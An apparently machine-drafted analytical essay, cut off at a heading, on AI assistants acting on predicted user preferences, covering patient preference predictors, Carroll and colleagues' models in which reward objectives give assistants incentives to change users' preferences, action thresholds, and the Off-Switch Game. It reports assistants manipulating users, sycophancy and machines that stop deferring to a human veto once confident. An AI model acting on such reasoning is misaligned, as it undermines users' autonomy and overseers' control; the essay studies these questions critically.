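Suppose your neighbour would happily sell you his old bicycle for £100, and you are certain of this. You still can't take the bicycle from his garden and leave £100 on his doorstep. You may be right that the deal would suit him, but he hasn't agreed to it. If you had asked, he might have changed the terms, for example by keeping the bell.

Even Chwang treats hypothetical consent as a less reputable justification than the actual consent he defends. Medicine uses something like it in substituted judgment, because nobody can ask an unconscious patient. But Wrigley, in *Consent for others*, questions whether a decision by people the patient never authorised is genuine consent. Relatives may be the best source of information about what she wanted, but in Wrigley's view this makes them only advisers. Wrigley also doubts that a surrogate could capture what the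 patient would have decided, or that surrogates get their authority from any special knowledge of it.

A debate about AI in medicine concerns the same question. Critics of the first preference predictors said that answers from demographically similar people were the wrong kind of evidence for respecting an individual's autonomy. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Earp and his co-authors proposed the P4, a language model tuned on the patient's own records, such as past treatment decisions. They argued that it might be more accurate than the earlier predictors and would reflect the patient's own reasons and values more directly.

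Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, summarises several objections to the P4. Mertes argues that the P4 only seems to make predictions about an individual, because AI can draw only probable conclusions from patterns across groups. Mertes adds that collecting enough data to improve the P4 would take more effort than encouraging people to write advance directives. Battisti also favours directives, and would use AI to help patients write them while they still can.

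Earp and colleagues reply that no relative or doctor can be certain of a patient's wishes either. They also think that decades of encouraging patients to write directives have achieved little. Many patients never write one, and Earp and colleagues cite a review that found no evidence that planning ahead makes people more likely to receive care that matches their goals. This is a reasonable answer to the practical objections, because doctors should want a decent prediction if the alternative is no information at all.

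Marco Annoni's objection would apply even to a perfect P4. In *Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?*, he argues that respecting someone's autonomy involves the person taking part in the decision, as well as delivering the right treatment. Earp and his co-authors answered that the P4 would preserve some of the patient's identity and agency because it would draw on what the patient had said and done. According to Marchegiani, Annoni found this unconvincing because he thinks the patient must have expressed the preference through a specific act of self-determination.

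In an example from Earp and colleagues, a P4 might predict that John would refuse to be kept alive when unable to communicate, and support this with an email he sent in 1990. A friend's father had just had a stroke, and John wrote that he would never want to live like that. The email is good evidence, and his doctors should certainly consider it, but John wrote it to comfort a friend, not to instruct a hospital. Annoni seems right that acting on the email differs from obeying a decision. Ronald Dworkin similarly refused to count a family's inference about a vigorous man as the man's own choice. Annoni still thinks the P4 is worth developing, both to honour who the patient was and to ease the burden on relatives.

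Treating a P4's output as hypothetical consent has a further problem. Its designers, Earp and colleagues, want it to identify the treatment that best fits the patient's deeper values, rather than predict what he would say. If a patient would have refused an intravenous drug because he feared needles, they don't think doctors should withhold it for that reason now that he is incapacitated. That policy may well be kinder, but nobody can defend it by claiming that he would have agreed to the drug, because he would have refused. If he were awake and competent, his refusal would be final, even if it conflicted with his values.

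### Predictors that leave the decision open

Marchegiani poses a dilemma for the P4's defenders. If a patient's records contain a clear statement about the treatment, her family would do better to read that statement, its date and the conversation around it. If they contain nothing relevant, the model relies on patterns from other people, but its answer still sounds as if it were based on knowledge of her. In one example, a woman has for most of her life repeated her church's teaching against withdrawing life support, but has recently told a friend that she has doubts. A model trained on all her messages would probably predict that she would follow the church's teaching, because it appears in more of them.

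The dilemma is slightly oversimplified. Records can contain dozens of small clues, none decisive on its own, and a model might combine them better than a tired family could. But families need to know whether they are reading the patient's own statement or a guess. Marchegiani proposes a "Patient Preference Retriever", which would search the records and show the patient's own words for and against a treatment, each with its source and date. It would leave some families undecided. It could also show them things the patient had kept from them, such as an affair, and expose the private messages of people who wrote to her.

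Others would use the technology earlier, while people still have capacity. *AI in End-of-Life Decision-making* (2025) describes a "Perfector" that would help people explore their values and put them into words. Earp and colleagues welcome a similar suggestion from two of their critics, that a P4 could draft an advance directive for the person to correct and approve. Nobody seems to have shown yet that either would work, and a person in a hurry might approve a draft she had barely read. Still, if she reads it and changes what is wrong, the result is her own decision rather than a prediction of it.

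She could also ask in advance for doctors to consult a P4 if she ever lost capacity. Earp and colleagues think doctors should then normally use it. Her request would give them a better reason to rely on the predictions, even though the predictions would be no more accurate.

### Asking Lena

Earp and colleagues repeatedly defend the P4 by comparing it with the alternative, which may be an exhausted son or nobody at all. For Lena's assistant, the alternative to a forecast is her actual answer, which makes an imperfect guess much harder to defend.

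The assistant's forecast is also about the wrong thing. For subsequent consent, it would need to predict that she won't mind having had projects turned down without her knowledge, but it only predicts an 80% chance that she will want to leave by spring. Suppose the chance that she won't mind is 60% if she wants to leave and 10% if she wants to stay. The overall chance is then (0.8 × 0.6) + (0.2 × 0.1), or 50%. These figures are invented, but an assistant could easily be confident that she will want to leave and have no idea whether she will mind what it did.

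Hypothetical consent helps even less. Lena likes her job, so if the assistant asked her today whether to refuse a good six-month project, she would probably say no. The assistant could get a different answer by imagining how she would respond in April, or after reading everything it has read about her company. But it would then be relying on her predicted or idealised self rather than on what she would say if asked today, and it would still need to explain why that self should overrule her.

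Both kinds of prediction are more useful when she can't answer. Suppose she is on an eleven-hour flight and someone starts using her card number to buy phones. The assistant can block the card until she lands. She would agree if it could reach her, and she will almost certainly approve afterwards. But as with the man on the bridge, it is also protecting something she wants now. When she lands, it should tell her what it did, and she can unblock the card if the phones turn out to be a present for her parents.

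However, the assistant can ask Lena about the project in another city, because she is at her desk and the client will wait until Friday. When it does, she says yes, as long as she can hand the project over to a colleague after three months. The assistant had only been trying to predict a yes or a no, so its prediction could not have included this condition.

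## What does an assistant learn when it is trained to satisfy one version of its user?

Lena's assistant got a useful answer by asking her. Whether an assistant asks, and what it does with an inconvenient answer, depends largely on what its developers rewarded in training. If they reward it for satisfying the user, some version of the user has to judge whether it did, and in most training methods nobody has deliberately chosen which version. Carroll and colleagues, who devised the example of Alice and her fast food, built a formal model to work out what follows from each choice.

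### One reward function, then several

Their model extends the Markov decision process, a standard way of describing a system that acts step by step. An ordinary Markov decision process has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward function R that scores every step. For Lena's assistant, the state might be her inbox and calendar, and the actions might include accepting a project, declining it or leaving the email alone. A policy specifies what to do in each state. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward over H steps, where H is the horizon:

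R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H)

Here, s is a state and a is an action. R stays the same throughout, so the sum cannot represent Lena changing her mind.

The extended version, a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, adds the user's cognitive state, written θ. This includes anything in the user's head that affects how they would rate a step, such as beliefs, moods and values. An action can change θ as well as the world. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, which can score any step, including steps the user lives through in a different cognitive state. For example, Lena can judge today what will happen to her next spring, and next spring she can judge what happened today.

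The main example is about a man called Bob. At each step, his assistant can show him conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which leaves him as he naturally is or returns him to that state. The two Bobs score the assistant's actions like this:

| | Assistant does nothing | Assistant shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | +100 |

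Natural Bob wants the assistant never to show him this material, even if he later becomes a conspiracy theorist, while Influenced Bob wants the assistant to always show it to him, even if he later stops being one. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best according to every reward function the user could come to have, as is clearly the case for Bob.

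A single reward function can take Bob's cognitive state into account as another fact about the world, but it must still give each step one number. The obvious choice is the score given by whichever Bob is living through the step, and using that score already favors that Bob's judgment over the other's.

The model also defines preference influence precisely. If the assistant always did nothing, the user's cognitive state would still change over time, with some probability for each path it might take. An assistant influences the user if its policy changes those probabilities. A training objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is best by that objective influences the user.

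Suppose Lena has an 80% chance of wanting to leave by spring if her assistant does nothing. If the assistant turns down long projects for her and this raises the chance to 95%, it has influenced her, even though she would probably have wanted to leave anyway. The definition includes unintended side effects, as well as influence that most people would welcome, such as a good maths tutor's.

### When it pays to change the user

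Real-time reward, perhaps the most intuitive objective, scores each step by the user's preferences at that step. Bob starts with his natural preferences, so the first conspiracy theory scores −100. By the next step he is a conspiracy theorist, and each further theory scores +100.

| Steps the assistant plans for | Total if it does nothing | Total if it always shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
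| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Over a horizon of three or more steps, the best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist straight away and keep him one. If natural Bob objected more strongly, scoring the first step at −1,000, the threshold would only rise from three steps to thirteen. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for simple cases with two selves and an irreversible change. If the changed self's long-run average reward is higher than any average available without the change, the change is always worthwhile over a long enough horizon.

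A defender of real-time reward might accept this, since Bob ends up more satisfied if the numbers are right, and it may seem snobbish to object. But the objective can also favour influence that neither self wants. In another example, the original self scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0, while the changed self scores them at 25 and 20. Both selves would rather be left alone. Over ten steps, leaving the user alone earns 50, while influencing them for nine steps and then stopping earns 185, because the influence turns the user into someone who scores both options higher.

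Recommender systems trained over long horizons to increase clicks use something close to real-time reward, since people click according to what they want at the time. One proposal is to make these systems short-sighted, so that they can't benefit from changing their users. This rules out slow campaigns of persuasion but encourages clickbait, which gets a click now but makes the user trust the site less later. YouTube tried longer horizons partly to avoid that.

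No planning horizon reliably removes an assistant's incentive to influence its user. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which influencing the user scores −10 for each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, while doing nothing scores 1 per step. Influence scores higher in total if the assistant plans for between 6 and 15 steps, but not if it plans for fewer or more. It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is planning. A recommender may choose one video at a time, but if its developers score each choice by the length of the whole session and keep retraining it on the results, it can end up behaving much like a system that plans the session.

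Letting the user judge everything at the end is even riskier. This objective, called final reward, doesn't count natural Bob's −100, because influence has changed him by the end. Influencing Bob earns more reward even in a single step, because the influenced Bob scores that step at +100, whereas an uninfluenced Bob would give +10 for being left alone.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training chatbots, has something in common with this. People compare finished answers, and developers train the model to produce answers that such people would prefer. The raters judge after reading, so an answer can score well by flattering them or hiding its faults. The similarity is loose, since one reply rarely changes what anybody values and the rater is usually not the eventual user. If each reply counts as one step, this training looks more like the short-sighted objective.

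### Derek becomes a poet

These problems make it attractive to train the assistant on the user's initial preferences and ignore any later changes. Because the assistant would not be rewarded for satisfying the changed preferences, it might seem to have no incentive to influence what the user prefers.

Carroll and colleagues test this idea, which they call initial reward, on an example adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would hate the life.

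An assistant trained on Derek's initial preferences pushes him into poetry, because he wanted to be a poet at the start. He then scores each step of his new life at −10, for a total of −1,000 after a hundred steps. The assistant keeps encouraging him because its training uses only his initial preferences, not these later scores. Its best policy would be the same even if his new life were a thousand times worse.

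So ignoring changes in the user doesn't remove the incentive to cause them. The first Derek could get what he wanted only by becoming someone who didn't want it. Even Ronald Dworkin, who gave earlier decisions more authority than most people do, would not support this assistant, because the unhappy Derek is competent and can change his mind.

In other cases the objective leads the assistant to keep people as they are. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the assistant learns his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he happens to return to his earlier views, it will try to convert him again. Another user, Charlie, talks to a therapy chatbot that learned from him what counts as a good conversation when he endorsed some unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may keep encouraging those patterns when he would otherwise have begun to question them. Retraining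 it every month might not help, because by then Charlie may sincerely ask for more of the same.

A milder kind of lock-in needs no frozen preferences, only an assistant that learns slowly. In the model by Tomašev and colleagues, the outdated picture that pulls on the user's values with strength α also moves towards those values, at a learning rate λ. Take Lena again, who now values her job at 6 while her assistant still puts it at 10. If we leave out the model's other forces, such as friends and new experiences, the two numbers meet at:

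(λ × 6 + α × 10) / (λ + α)

They meet at 8 when α and λ are both 0.1, so Lena has lost half of her change of mind. If the assistant learns three times as fast, they meet at 7. If it learns at only 0.02, they meet at about 9.3, and she is nearly back where she started.

In all three cases the assistant ends up with a perfectly accurate picture of Lena. A company that checked only the picture's accuracy would see the error fall to zero and might consider the assistant a success. Another assumption of the model is that people use an assistant more when it matches their values, whether or not those values still suit their circumstances. Tomašev and colleagues call the result a trust trap. Lena could keep returning to the assistant because it agrees completely with her about a job that no longer suits her.

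They recommend assistants that adapt as users' values change, which seems right but incomplete. An assistant that updates quickly will also adapt to what a user wants during a bad week, or to a change in values that the assistant itself caused.

### Eight objectives compared

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in all.

| Objective | Whose preferences count | What the assistant is rewarded for | How it fails |
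|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | At each step, the self who lives it | Satisfaction as it happens, added up | It pays to turn Bob into someone easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The self at the end | Ending with a user who approves of what happened | Earlier objections vanish, so it pays to influence Bob even in one step |
| Initial reward | The self at the start | Doing what that self wanted throughout | It can lock in old preferences or leave Derek miserable |
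| Natural shifts reward | The selves the user would probably have become without the assistant | Satisfying those selves at each step | It still pushes Derek into poetry, and gives no credit for helping people change for the better |
| Constrained real-time reward | The self who lives each step | Satisfaction as it happens, provided the user's preferences develop as they would have without the assistant | It rules out even welcome influence, and often leaves the assistant with nothing to do |
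| Myopic reward | The self living the current step | Satisfaction with the next action only | It serves clickbait and can't plan ahead |
| Privileged reward | One chosen self, such as the idealised self | Doing what that self wants throughout | Somebody has to choose the self, and serving it can still change the user into someone else |
| ParetoUD | Every self the user could become | Finding a policy that no self thinks worse than doing nothing, and that can't be improved for one self without costing another | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

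A developer who decided to serve the predicted self could end up using either of two rewards in this table. Natural shifts reward uses a forecast of who Lena would become if the assistant did nothing, while final reward uses who she is at the end of her interactions with the assistant.

The difference matters when Lena will want to leave only if the assistant turns down her long projects all winter. Final reward is higher if the assistant refuses the projects, because she would then give leaving a 10, whereas she would give staying only a 6 if left alone. Under natural shifts reward, both options are scored by the preferences Lena would have if left alone. She would then prefer staying, so the assistant should accept the projects.

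Rewarding an assistant for accurate forecasts can also lead it to make them come true. Suppose the company trains it to lower its Brier score. If Lena has an 80% chance of wanting to leave and the assistant says 80%, its expected score is 0.16. If it makes her job dull enough to raise the chance to 95%, and says 95%, its expected score improves to 0.0475 and it remains perfectly calibrated.

The assistant would earn the same score by making Lena so contented that her chance of wanting to leave fell to 5%, so the training favors neither outcome. Tomašev and colleagues mention the general danger that assistants may acquire a hidden incentive to make people more predictable. Scoring only forecasts that the assistant neither revealed nor acted on would remove the reward for meddling, though the company would need a separate way to reward usefulness.

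### Giving every self a veto

The last objective in the table is the most cautious. Carroll and colleagues call a policy unambiguously desirable if every self the user could become thinks it at least as good as the assistant doing nothing. In symbols, for every reachable θ:

EU_θ(policy) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing)

EU_θ is the expected total reward when R_θ scores every step. ParetoUD then searches the policies that pass this test for one that can't be made better for one self without being made worse for another. This has an advantage over adding up the selves' scores, as Pettigrew does, because each self compares two policies only on its own scale, so it doesn't matter if one self gives higher scores than another.

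Sometimes the test allows the assistant to act. Suppose Taylor can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and the assistant can persuade Taylor to do either. The future cook and the future teacher each prefer their own career, but every version of Taylor, including the present one, thinks that staying stuck is worst. Persuading Taylor towards either career therefore passes the test. But the objective doesn't determine which career to choose, so a tie-break in the software could determine Taylor's career.

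Doing nothing is the only option that passes for Bob. Natural Bob scores each conspiracy theory 110 below doing nothing, and his veto holds however much influenced Bob likes them. The same rule forbids Derek's assistant from mentioning poetry encouragingly, and it would forbid Lena's assistant from turning down her projects, because she objects now.

Those results seem fine, but the rule also forbids much more. Diana is tired and scrolling on the sofa, and she doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to work out. Once she has exercised, she will feel energised and want the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Carroll and colleagues give her case the same numbers as Bob's, so the rule forbids the nudge. They consider leaving her alone roughly acceptable and find it hard to say whether nudging her would be.

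Many people would let the trainer nudge Diana but not let Bob's assistant convert him. An objective that depends only on the numbers must treat the two cases the same, because their numbers are identical. The differences that seem to matter are that conspiracy theories are usually false and that Diana may have signed up for a trainer because she wanted someone to push her to exercise.

The rule also permits fewer ways to help as assistants get better at changing people, because it gives a veto to every self that an available policy could bring about. An assistant that became able to turn Lena into a gambler would have to satisfy the gambler too, even if it had no plans to change her.

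In some cases, though, the rule is too lenient. Pettigrew's eager parent preferred adoption before and after he adopted, but would have been better off staying child-free. Neither his earlier nor his later self would veto a nudge towards adoption, so the rule would allow it.

### What counts as doing nothing?

The definition of influence and the veto rule both compare the assistant with one that does nothing, but it isn't always clear what counts as doing nothing. A recommender system has to show the user something. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as doing nothing, and they admit this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

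Lena's case has the same difficulty. A client offers her a long project and wants an answer by Friday. How much an assistant changes by declining the offer depends on what doing nothing means. If it means the email goes unanswered, the offer lapses anyway and declining changes very little. If it means Lena reads the email and answers it herself, she accepts, so declining changes her whole winter. The second baseline is surely the right one for her, but the mathematics works equally well with either.

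A badly chosen baseline can also make the veto rule far too easy to satisfy. After two years, Lena may rely on her assistant for every deadline. If it did nothing, she would miss a tax payment and two flights. Every version of her would prefer almost any policy to an assistant that does nothing, including a policy that also steered her career. A fairer baseline is a life in which she never had the assistant, but after two years nobody can observe that life.

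The model is also idealised in assuming that the assistant knows every self the user could become and how each one arises. Carroll and colleagues suggest learning this from many different people, assuming that people in the same cognitive state change in the same ways. That would again treat Lena as a typical case. They point out that the difficulties remain even with perfect knowledge, which if anything makes their negative results more convincing. Small invented examples are enough to show that an objective can fail, but not how often it would.

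In the model, a person's reward functions can score what the assistant does at each step, but they can't directly score how the person moves from one outlook to another. Bob might be happy to become religious after a year of reading and talking to believers, but not after a year of an assistant hiding everything else from him, which is close to what most people mean by manipulation.

### Should an assistant aim at preferences at all?

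Carroll and colleagues conclude that developers face a trade-off. They can restrict assistants to help that no version of the user would object to, which may mean very little help, or they can make contestable judgments about which influence is acceptable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, whose co-authors include Carroll, think the problem begins with treating preference satisfaction as the goal.

They argue, in part, that reward functions describe people badly. A common method assumes that a person picks an option with probability proportional to exp(β × its expected utility), where β measures how reliably they pick what they value most. If Alice orders a burger over a salad nine times out of ten and β is 1, the method infers that she values the burger about 2.2 units more than the salad. It treats the one salad order as random noise. But people's mistakes follow patterns, and Alice may order burgers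 mostly when she is tired and regret it.

A reward function also assumes that any two options can be ranked. Lena might not prefer nursing to her present job, or her job to nursing, and a £500 pay rise might not settle it. If she were indifferent, the £500 would settle it. None of the eight objectives can represent "I can't compare them", because each needs a number for every step.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues defend the alternative of holding an assistant to the standards of its role, which does better with Bob and Diana. Getting reluctant clients to exercise is part of a trainer's job, whereas no reasonable account of a general assistant's job includes recruiting conspiracy theorists. The standards supply information that was missing from the numbers. But most of a good assistant's job is still doing what its user wants, so when Alice cancels her rule about food, the assistant's developers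 still have to decide how much her earlier preference counts.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) keep preferences but focus on managing how they develop. They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, a sense of identity, and abstract values. Alice's desire for a burger is a short-term want, while her idea of herself as someone who looks after her health is part of her sense of identity. They think an assistant should be judged by how it affects all four layers over time. For example, the changes should be coherent and grounded in accurate information, and the user should endorse them on reflection.

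The psychology research they review is a good reason to take this seriously. People tend to value an option more after choosing it and less after rejecting it, especially if their preference was weak to begin with. Their answers also depend on how a question is worded. So an assistant may be shaping what Lena wants even if it only asks her to choose between two projects.

"Endorse on reflection" still leaves open which self does the reflecting. Influenced Bob may reflect at length and endorse everything. An assistant whose job is to guide someone's values also has more licence to interfere than one that only books flights. The requirement of accurate information is the most promising part, because outsiders can check it without first deciding which Bob to serve.

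Developers may also have reasons to change how people express their preferences. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) studies ways to influence people so that their answers fit a training method's assumptions about them. People might judge a clip of a robot by the rewards it collects in the clip, or by how far it falls short of the best it could have done. If they judge on one basis and the method assumes the other, it will infer their preferences incorrectly. The paper works with a single true reward function, which the method is meant to recover, so teaching people to answer as the method assumes needn't change what they want. That approach is reasonable for a robot's route, but it is less clearly harmless for a question like Lena's, because she may work out what she wants as she answers.

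### How far can language models move people?

Tomašev and colleagues cite three experiments with real language models that suggest this kind of influence is possible. Jakesch and colleagues found in a 2023 randomised experiment that writing with help from an opinionated language model shifted people's own views on policy issues. Salvi and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4, now an old model, was more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time when it had basic demographic information about the person. Costello and colleagues found in 2024 that short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months.

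In each of these experiments, the model pushed people toward a particular view. The experiments show that a language model can change people's minds, as Bob's example assumes, but they don't test whether a model learns to do so because it is rewarded for satisfying users. The closest evidence that Carroll and colleagues offer is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell people what they want to hear. We would expect sycophancy if training rewards approval, but flattering someone's opinion is very different from changing it.

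Costello's result is also the reverse of Bob's story. Most people would be glad if an assistant used good evidence to talk Bob out of a conspiracy theory, and appalled if it talked him into one. But the veto rule forbids both conversations if the Bob who holds the theory would rather keep it.

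## When should an assistant act, ask or wait?

Lena's assistant asked her about the project in another city and learned something it could not have guessed. But an assistant that asked about everything would be exhausting. Designers' standard method for choosing is to compare how much acting, asking and doing nothing would each be worth to the user on average.

### Two thresholds

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, explained the method using LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read a user's email and helped schedule meetings. After training on about 500 messages that called for scheduling and 500 that didn't, LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on that probability, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

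Suppose a client asks to meet Lena at three on Thursday, when she is due at the dentist. She has allowed her assistant to move appointments, and the dentist will move this one back if asked. If Lena wants it moved, moving it is worth 6 to her, in arbitrary units. If she doesn't, moving it is worth −6, because she has to sort out the mess. Let p be the probability that she wants it moved. Moving the appointment is worth 6p − 6(1 − p) on average, or −6 + 12p, and doing nothing is worth 0.

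If these were the only options, the assistant should act whenever p is above 0.5. More generally, if a wanted act does the user B units of good and an unwanted one does L units of harm, the threshold is L / (L + B).

The assistant can also ask. A needless question has a value of −1 for Lena. If she does want the appointment moved, asking first is worth 4 instead of 6, because she has to stop and answer. Asking is therefore worth −1 + 5p on average, which is better than doing nothing when p is above 0.2. Acting is better than asking only when p is above 5/7, or about 0.71. Between 0.5 and 0.71, acting is better than doing nothing, but asking is better than both.

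| Chance that Lena wants it | Silence | Ask | Act | Act, if a mistake is irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | −0.5 | −4.8 | −26.4 |
| 40% | 0 | 1.0 | −1.2 | −15.6 |
| 80% | 0 | 3.0 | 3.6 | −1.2 |
| 95% | 0 | 3.75 | 5.4 | 4.2 |

The values change with the situation. Horvitz points out that an unwanted act does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting. LookOut also did less when it was missing information. If it couldn't identify the day an email referred to, it showed the user the relevant week and left the rest to them. Lena's assistant could likewise look up the dentist's free times without booking one.

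LookOut came with default values, but users could change them or set the two thresholds directly. That seems important for any assistant of this kind, because whoever picks these numbers decides how often the assistant acts.

### The chance of what, exactly?

In this table, p is the probability that Lena wants the act, which for declining a good project today may be 5%. Using the 80% forecast about her job instead would lead the assistant to decline her long projects. The formula gives an answer with either number, so someone has to decide which version of Lena the assistant serves before calculating anything.

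Even the right p is hard to estimate from behaviour. Jung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *When Should an AI Act?*, distinguish the scene an assistant can observe from what the scene means to the user. Their model is untested, but the distinction is sensible. An empty evening in Lena's calendar might be free time, or the only evening she has kept for herself.

The assistant's records can also mislead it. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of assistants that take the initiative, notes that these records show when users reject bad suggestions, but not whether they needed help when the assistant stayed silent. If the assistant learns only from users' responses, it will favour moments when people readily accept help, and it may overlook people who would have benefited.

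### Waiting keeps the other options open

In the table, silence is worth 0 because the assistant makes only one decision. Tang and colleagues treat the problem as a series of decisions, in which an assistant that stays silent now can watch for longer and act later. Silence is then worth as much as the best later choice, and the assistant should speak up or act only if doing so is worth more.

Suppose p is 0.75. The table's formulas give a value of 3 for acting and 2.75 for asking. But Lena will read the client's email within the hour, and her reply will show whether she wants to move the dentist appointment. If moving it would still be worth 5 at that point, waiting is worth 0.75 × 5, or 3.75. Waiting is then the best choice, even though p is above the threshold for acting. If the dentist's office closes in ten minutes, waiting loses most of its value.

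Under the same framework, courtesy aside, a question is worth asking only if some possible answer would change what the assistant knows, is allowed to do or should do next. For example, an assistant gains nothing by asking Lena about the appointment if it will move it whatever she says.

Tang and colleagues also include an option between asking and acting, which is to offer something the user can reject, such as a suggestion or a draft. This may be the best use of a moderately confident guess. Lena can delete a draft reply to the client in a second, and if it's good, she saves ten minutes.

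### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Now suppose the dentist has a long waiting list, and someone else will take Lena's appointment as soon as she gives it up. Moving it is still worth 6 if she wants that, but −30 if she doesn't. Acting is therefore worth −30 + 36p, which is better than asking only when p is above 29/31, or about 0.94. An assistant that is 80% sure should now ask, although it would have been right to move the appointment when the dentist could move it back.

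At such a high threshold, slight overconfidence matters. If the assistant estimates a probability of 95% when the true probability is 90%, it will act for an average gain of 2.4, when asking would have gained 3.5.

An undo button also helps only if the user learns of the mistake in time. Suppose Lena would notice half of the unwanted changes in time to reverse them. The average loss from a mistake is then 18, halfway between 6 and 30, and the assistant should act only if its probability of being right is above about 0.89. Declining a project has the same problem, because the client may have hired someone else by the time Lena finds out.

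### Benefits cannot buy permission

The example so far assumes that Lena has allowed the assistant to move appointments. If she hasn't, Tang and colleagues rule out the act, even at a p of 0.999. Their assistant keeps a record of what the user has permitted, for what purpose and until when. Only a verified decision by the user, such as giving or withdrawing consent, can change this record. If Lena has accepted the last ten suggestions, she would probably agree to the eleventh, but that doesn't count as permission. The assistant may still ask her for it.

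Treating authorisation as a constraint avoids two problems with subtracting a penalty from the expected benefit of acting without permission. If the penalty is 20, an assistant that expects to do 25 units of good will still act without permission. The assistant also estimates the benefit itself, so an error in its estimate could give it a power that Lena never granted.

A second constraint applies even to authorised acts. Tang and colleagues would rule out any act whose chance of causing a severe loss is above a set limit. If a loss of 30 counts as severe and the limit is 1%, the assistant may give up the dentist's appointment only when p is at least 0.99, although acting has the higher expected value from 0.94.

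A strict rule about permission will sometimes prevent help that nobody could sensibly refuse. It would stop the assistant from blocking Lena's stolen card while she was on a plane, unless she had permitted that beforehand. This is a real drawback, and it may justify a narrow exception for emergencies. But most such emergencies are foreseeable, and Lena could have authorised this one in a sentence. A general exception for acts with large expected benefits would turn the constraint back into a penalty, which a large enough benefit could outweigh.

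### Why would a machine accept a veto?

Perhaps a well-designed assistant wouldn't need such a constraint, because it would work out that it should defer. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows when this is true. In the game, a machine tries to do what is good for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act without consulting her, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the act and wait for her to either allow it or switch the machine off.

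Suppose the act is worth +10 to her with probability q and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 20q − 10 on average. If she always recognises and stops a bad act, proposing the act is worth 10q, because the bad outcomes become 0. Her veto therefore adds 10(1 − q) whenever q is at least 0.5. The last column below shows what the veto adds if she makes the wrong choice 5% of the time.

| q | Act at once | Let her veto it | Gain from the veto | Gain if she errs 5% of the time |
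|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.4 |

If the person always chooses well, the gain is never negative, and it is positive as long as the machine thinks the act could turn out either good or bad. This was encouraging because a machine with a fixed goal usually has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't achieve the goal afterwards. A machine that is uncertain about its goal can instead take the person's pressing the switch as a sign that the act was probably bad.

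But the gain shrinks as the machine's predictions improve. The veto adds 3 when q is 0.7 but only 0.1 when q is 0.99, so even a slight inconvenience from asking her would cancel it. If she also makes mistakes, at the same rate e whether the act would turn out well or badly, the gain is 10(1 − q − e), which is positive only if the machine is more likely to be wrong than she is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a machine sometimes shouldn't defer, and that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, for example, shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

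This is a mathematical form of the evidentiary view, which Ronald Dworkin rejected. On that view, we let people decide because they usually know their own interests best. The machine in the game has no other reason to defer, so it has none once it can predict a person's interests better than the person can. On Dworkin's own view, Lena's veto has the same authority at 99% as at 70%, because the decision is about her life.

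A designer has good reason to treat her veto as a constraint as well, rather than add a fixed bonus to the sum when the assistant lets her decide. A bonus of 2 would turn the −0.4 in the table into +1.6. But if the stakes were ten times higher, her mistakes would make deferring worth 4 less than acting, and the bonus would no longer cover the difference. The assistant would then defer to her on small decisions, such as lunch, but overrule her on large ones, such as her career.

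Making the machine more unsure than its evidence warrants isn't a good solution either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a machine does the most good when its uncertainty matches its evidence.

### Mistaking a change of mind for an error

Later work mostly confirms that deference based on uncertainty is fragile. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that uses a person's orders to infer what she wants. If her orders sometimes don't suit her preferences, a robot with a correct model of her does better by following its estimate of what she wants than by always obeying. In their simulations, the robot obeyed less and less as it learned, until it followed only the orders it would have chosen anyway.

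Two of their assumptions matter for Alice. The first is that her preferences stay fixed, so after three years of salads, an order for a burger would look like a mistake rather than a change of mind. The second is that the robot's model includes everything she cares about. Milli and colleagues find that a robot whose model leaves something out obeys less than it should, while one whose model includes irrelevant extras obeys more. An assistant with no information about Alice's brother can't explain why she would want burgers tonight, and may treat a correct order as an error.

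They recommend erring on the side of obedience while such models are unreliable. They also suggest treating a robot's refusal of a person's first order as a warning sign. Under one common method of estimating preferences, a robot should nearly always obey that order, so if it would refuse, its model is probably missing something.

Two further papers generalise the game. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any machine beliefs and any pattern of human error. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the person first communicates her preferences. If she is imperfectly rational, the machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is still uncertain about those preferences.

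### When each side knows something different

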